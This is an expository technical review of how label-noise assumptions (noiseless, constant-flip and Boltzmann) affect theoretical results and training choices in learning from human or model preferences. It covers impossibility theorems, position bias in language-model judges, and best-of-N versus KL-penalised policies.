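Aouad and colleagues generated noiseless labels with a fixed reward model. The model scored each response separately, so the order of the two responses couldn't affect the label. The response with the higher score won, and the researchers broke exact ties at random. These labels are noiseless because the experiment defines the model's scores as the true reward. If a developer uses the same model as a substitute for people, any departures from human preferences are errors, and scoring the same responses again would only repeat them.

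A rule-based checker, such as a program that compares a mathematical answer with a key, also gives the same answer the same score every time. It has only two scores, one for right and one for wrong, so two answers either tie exactly or differ by the full gap between the scores. But its errors also repeat, so a checker that rejects "0.5" because the key says "1/2" will do so every time. It also scores any two correct solutions as equally good, which poorly describes what most readers want.

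A language model judge that reads both answers in one prompt may favour whichever comes first. Suppose the order determines its label for 20% of pairs and it labels the rest correctly. If the developer shows each pair in one randomly chosen order and turns off random sampling, the judge can repeat every label exactly, yet about 10% of the labels are wrong. The developer could find the affected pairs by also showing the answers in the opposite order, then drop those pairs or record them as ties.

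Swapping the order doesn't expose a consistent preference for one style. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) tested for such a preference on 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, selecting two correct answers for each. The writer model backtracked in only one of the two, abandoning a line of reasoning and trying another. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, both with standard labelling instructions and with a brief request to choose the better response.

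Whether these labels are wrong depends on their purpose. Someone comparing two correct answers may reasonably prefer the more direct one. But it isn't always clear in advance which problems will require backtracking, and Zhao and colleagues argue that training on such labels discourages backtracking even on problems where it would have caught a mistake. The experiment used one judge, so other models may have weaker or different preferences.

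### Impossibility results under other kinds of noise

Theorists sometimes assume noiseless labels to show that a task is impossible even with perfect labellers. Such a result also holds for constant-flip noise. If a method could find the best policy from labels of which a random 5% are reversed, someone with noiseless labels could reverse 5% of them at random and use the method to find the best policy, contradicting the theorem.

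Experimenters do the same thing when they simulate careless labellers, as in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). The argument also applies to error rates that depend on something the learner can observe, such as response length.

The argument doesn't work for Boltzmann noise. To imitate a Boltzmann labeller, one would have to reverse each label with probability 1/(1 + exp(β × gap)), and noiseless labels don't reveal the gap.

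Zhao and colleagues describe a language model as a set of m strategies and a rule that assigns strategies to queries. Training can change only the rule. The rule can't distinguish all queries, so it has to assign the same strategy to many of them. Their main theorem is that for any training method, there is some measure of quality on which it does badly, even with unlimited noiseless labels. On that measure, the best achievable average quality is higher than the method's by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m.

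In an invented example, a model must use the same strategy, direct or careful, for three queries it can't tell apart. In case 1, the direct strategy scores 1, 1 and 0, and the careful one scores 0.9 each time, so the careful strategy has the higher total (2.7 against 2). In case 2, the direct strategy scores 1, 1 and 0.8, and the careful one scores 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, so the direct strategy has the higher total (2.8 against 1.3). The table shows the share of labels that favour the direct strategy on each query.

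| Labels | Case 1: careful is better | Case 2: direct is better |
|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | 100%, 100%, 0% | 100%, 100%, 0% |
| 5% reversed | 95%, 95%, 5% | 95%, 95%, 5% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 52%, 52%, 29% | 69%, 69%, 48% |

A learner given the Boltzmann curve can convert the last row into gaps and add them up. The sum is −0.7 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so the learner chooses correctly both times. The impossibility result therefore applies to constant-flip labels but not to these Boltzmann labels, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

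Unlimited Boltzmann labels contain all the information in unlimited noiseless labels, because the majority label for each pair is the noiseless one. They also reveal the size of the gap between the two options' scores. Calling unlimited noiseless labels "idealized" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that any real labels would be less informative.

Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can rely on this extra information. Errors may not track the strength of a preference, and even if they do, the learner has to know the exact curve. An example by Wang and colleagues supports the second point. Of three final states, s₁ beats s₂ in 70% of labels, s₂ beats s₃ in 80%, and s₁ beats s₃ in 90.3%. A logistic curve explains this with rewards of 0.85, 0 and −1.39. A curve made of straight lines explains it equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now suppose one action leads to s₁ 61%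 of the time and to s₃ otherwise, while another always leads to s₂. The risky action is worth −0.02 under the first set of rewards and +0.005 under the second, so the better action depends on which curve is right. (The printed proof has 39% and 61% the other way round, and with those numbers s₂ is the better choice under both.)

Another theorem by Zhao and colleagues covers a labeller who prefers A to B with probability u(A)/(u(A) + u(B)), where u is quality. This is Boltzmann noise applied to the logarithm of quality, so the labels reveal the ratio of the two qualities but not their difference. The labeller prefers A 75% of the time whether the qualities are 0.9 and 0.3 or 0.09 and 0.03. The learner can't distinguish a query where the choice matters from one where it hardly does, and the shortfall can grow at least in proportion to m.

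Impossibility results for noiseless labels also hold approximately under ordinary Boltzmann noise when there are few labels and the gaps are large. If every gap is at least 8, a dataset of 100 labels has at most about a 3% chance of containing an error, so the noise can raise any method's success rate by at most about 3 percentage points.

### Positive results and near ties

If each pair can be labeled an unlimited number of times, a method that works with noiseless labels also works under constant-flip or Boltzmann noise, because the learner can first take the majority label for each pair. With limited labels, a positive result for noiseless labels may fail under Boltzmann noise if it depends on near ties, because their labels become almost random.

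*Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies a learner that sees labeled pairs of samples from an unknown distribution. Without noise, each label identifies the sample that is more probable under that distribution. In the paper's simplest example, the distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean. The sample closer to the mean is more probable, so a noiseless label shows which side of the pair's midpoint the mean is on.

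After n pairs, the mean must lie between the nearest midpoint below it and the nearest one above it. The width of this interval shrinks in proportion to 1/n and is about 0.0035 after 1,000 pairs. Averaging the same 2,000 samples without using the labels gives a standard error of 0.022, which shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

The two labels that set the ends of the interval come from pairs whose midpoint almost coincides with the mean, so the two samples in each pair are nearly equally probable. With 1,000 pairs, their log-probabilities typically differ by around 0.002, and a Boltzmann labeller with β = 1 would label them correctly about 50.05% of the time, so the fast rate disappears. Each pair of samples provides 2 units of Fisher information about the mean, and a Boltzmann label adds at most 0.5, so the labels reduce the error by at most 11%.

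Constant-flip noise does less damage here. If the learner treats labels as strict constraints, a single reversed label rules out the true mean. But the learner can instead look for the mean that contradicts the fewest labels, which keeps the 1/n rate because labels near a tie are still mostly right.

| Result proved for noiseless labels | Under constant-flip noise | Under Boltzmann noise |
|---|---|---|
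| Impossible with unlimited labels | Still impossible | May become possible |
| Possible with unlimited labels of every pair | Still possible | Still possible |
| Fast with limited labels | Can stay fast | May become slow |

Results proved for Boltzmann labels may also fail for noiseless ones. Wang and colleagues describe an interface that turns comparisons into rewards for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. When the remaining candidate reward functions disagree about a trajectory, the interface asks the labeller to compare it many times with one fixed trajectory, then uses the known noise curve to convert the share of wins into a reward. This method depends on the labeller making mistakes, so its guarantee is worse for a more reliable labeller. The number of comparisons in the guarantee grows as 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the noise curve. For reward gaps of up to 5,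 raising β from 1 to 2 multiplies this number by about 5,400, and for noiseless labels it is infinite.

Noise can also change which training method does best, so a developer who tests only with noiseless labels could choose the wrong one. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares SPO, which learns from comparisons without fitting a separate model of them, with training on a fitted reward model. Fitting a reward model had limited value when the simulated labeller was always right. When some labels were randomly reversed, SPO did about as well as the reward-model method in some environments but noticeably worse in others, probably because a reward model averages out some of the errors.

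### What the learner needs to know

A learner can find the optimal actions from regret-based labels if they rank behaviors correctly. A developer who needs only the optimal actions can therefore ignore noise if there are enough labels to show which behavior the majority prefers in each comparison, and if the agent will act in the same environment the labels describe.

Noiseless labels that compare outcomes don't determine which risks are worth taking, and choosing the von Neumann winner doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a gamble pays 1 with probability 60% and loses 10 otherwise, while the safe action pays 0. The gamble has the better outcome 60% of the time, so it is the von Neumann winner under noiseless labels, even though it loses 3.4 on average. Wang and colleagues note that the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy if labels follow a reward function and transitions are deterministic,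 but the transitions in this example are random.

A developer who trains a policy with a KL penalty also needs to know the size of the reward gaps between responses. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and τ = 1, the best policy gives the better response a probability of 73% when the gap is 1 and 95% when it is 3. Noiseless labels are the same in both cases, so they can't determine how strongly the policy should favour the better response.

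Best-of-N sampling avoids part of this problem. It draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest fitted reward, so only the order of the rewards matters. Aouad and colleagues measure the distance between the best-of-N policy and the reference model with the standard formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.2 for N = 8. A developer can therefore control how far the policy moves by choosing N, without knowing the gaps between rewards. A KL-penalised policy still depends on those gaps, even if τ is adjusted to give the same distance. For example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 lead to a different policy from rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0, although their order is the same.

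Some numerical feedback can supply information that rankings omit. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that adding numerical judgements to the rankings, in a number proportional to log² m, keeps the shortfall within a constant factor. They suggest asking labellers to flag especially poor responses or to state how strong a preference is. This would help only if people's numbers reflect the true differences between responses.

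### Reasons theorists give

Knox and colleagues argue that noiseless labels are worth analyzing because they are possible, even if rare, and because studying them helps explain learning when noise is low. The argument about low noise is convincing, since a small dataset with large gaps is practically noiseless, and partial return then fails in the gambling task much as the theorem predicts. The argument that noiseless labels are possible is weak for human labels but stronger for fixed reward models and rule-based checkers.

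The paper also cites precedent, including Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's 2004 work, which treated demonstrations as optimal. This precedent shows that assuming noiseless labels is common, but it doesn't show that the assumption is safe. The paper's theorem about regret also covers noisy labels, so it doesn't depend on any of these defences.

Zhao and colleagues assume noiseless, unlimited labels to separate the limits of comparisons as a data format from the effects of too little data or careless labellers. This is a good reason for the assumption, and their conclusion still holds under constant-flip noise. It holds under Boltzmann noise only if the learner can't use the error rates, so the theorem's practical relevance depends on whether their doubts about the noise curve are justified.

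*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the noiseless case to study how the choice of actions to compare affects learning, as a step towards a more general theorem. Without noise, the learner can discard any action that has lost once, so it can find the best of ten actions by comparing every pair once, which takes 45 comparisons. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the best action would survive its nine comparisons only 63% of the time. Assuming noiseless labels is harmless in a proof that later restores the noise, but the elimination rule would be a poor method for real labels.

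Economists have a longer tradition of assuming error-free choices. In revealed preference theory, an analyst looks for a preference that explains every observed choice exactly. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) analyse both this case and one in which people make errors, and give conditions under which the estimates approach the true preference in each. They try to recover only the preference order, so they don't need errors to reveal how strongly people prefer one option to another.

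Jourdan and colleagues instead want to explain why training on preferences works much better in practice than training on good examples alone. They note that the modest benefit they can prove for Boltzmann labels doesn't fully explain this. The faster rate for noiseless labels looks like a better explanation, but it requires labels that stay reliable on near ties, where human labels are probably least reliable. It also requires a learner that treats labels as strict constraints. Most developers fit a Boltzmann model, which Jourdan and colleagues show keeps the slower rate even when the labels are noiseless.
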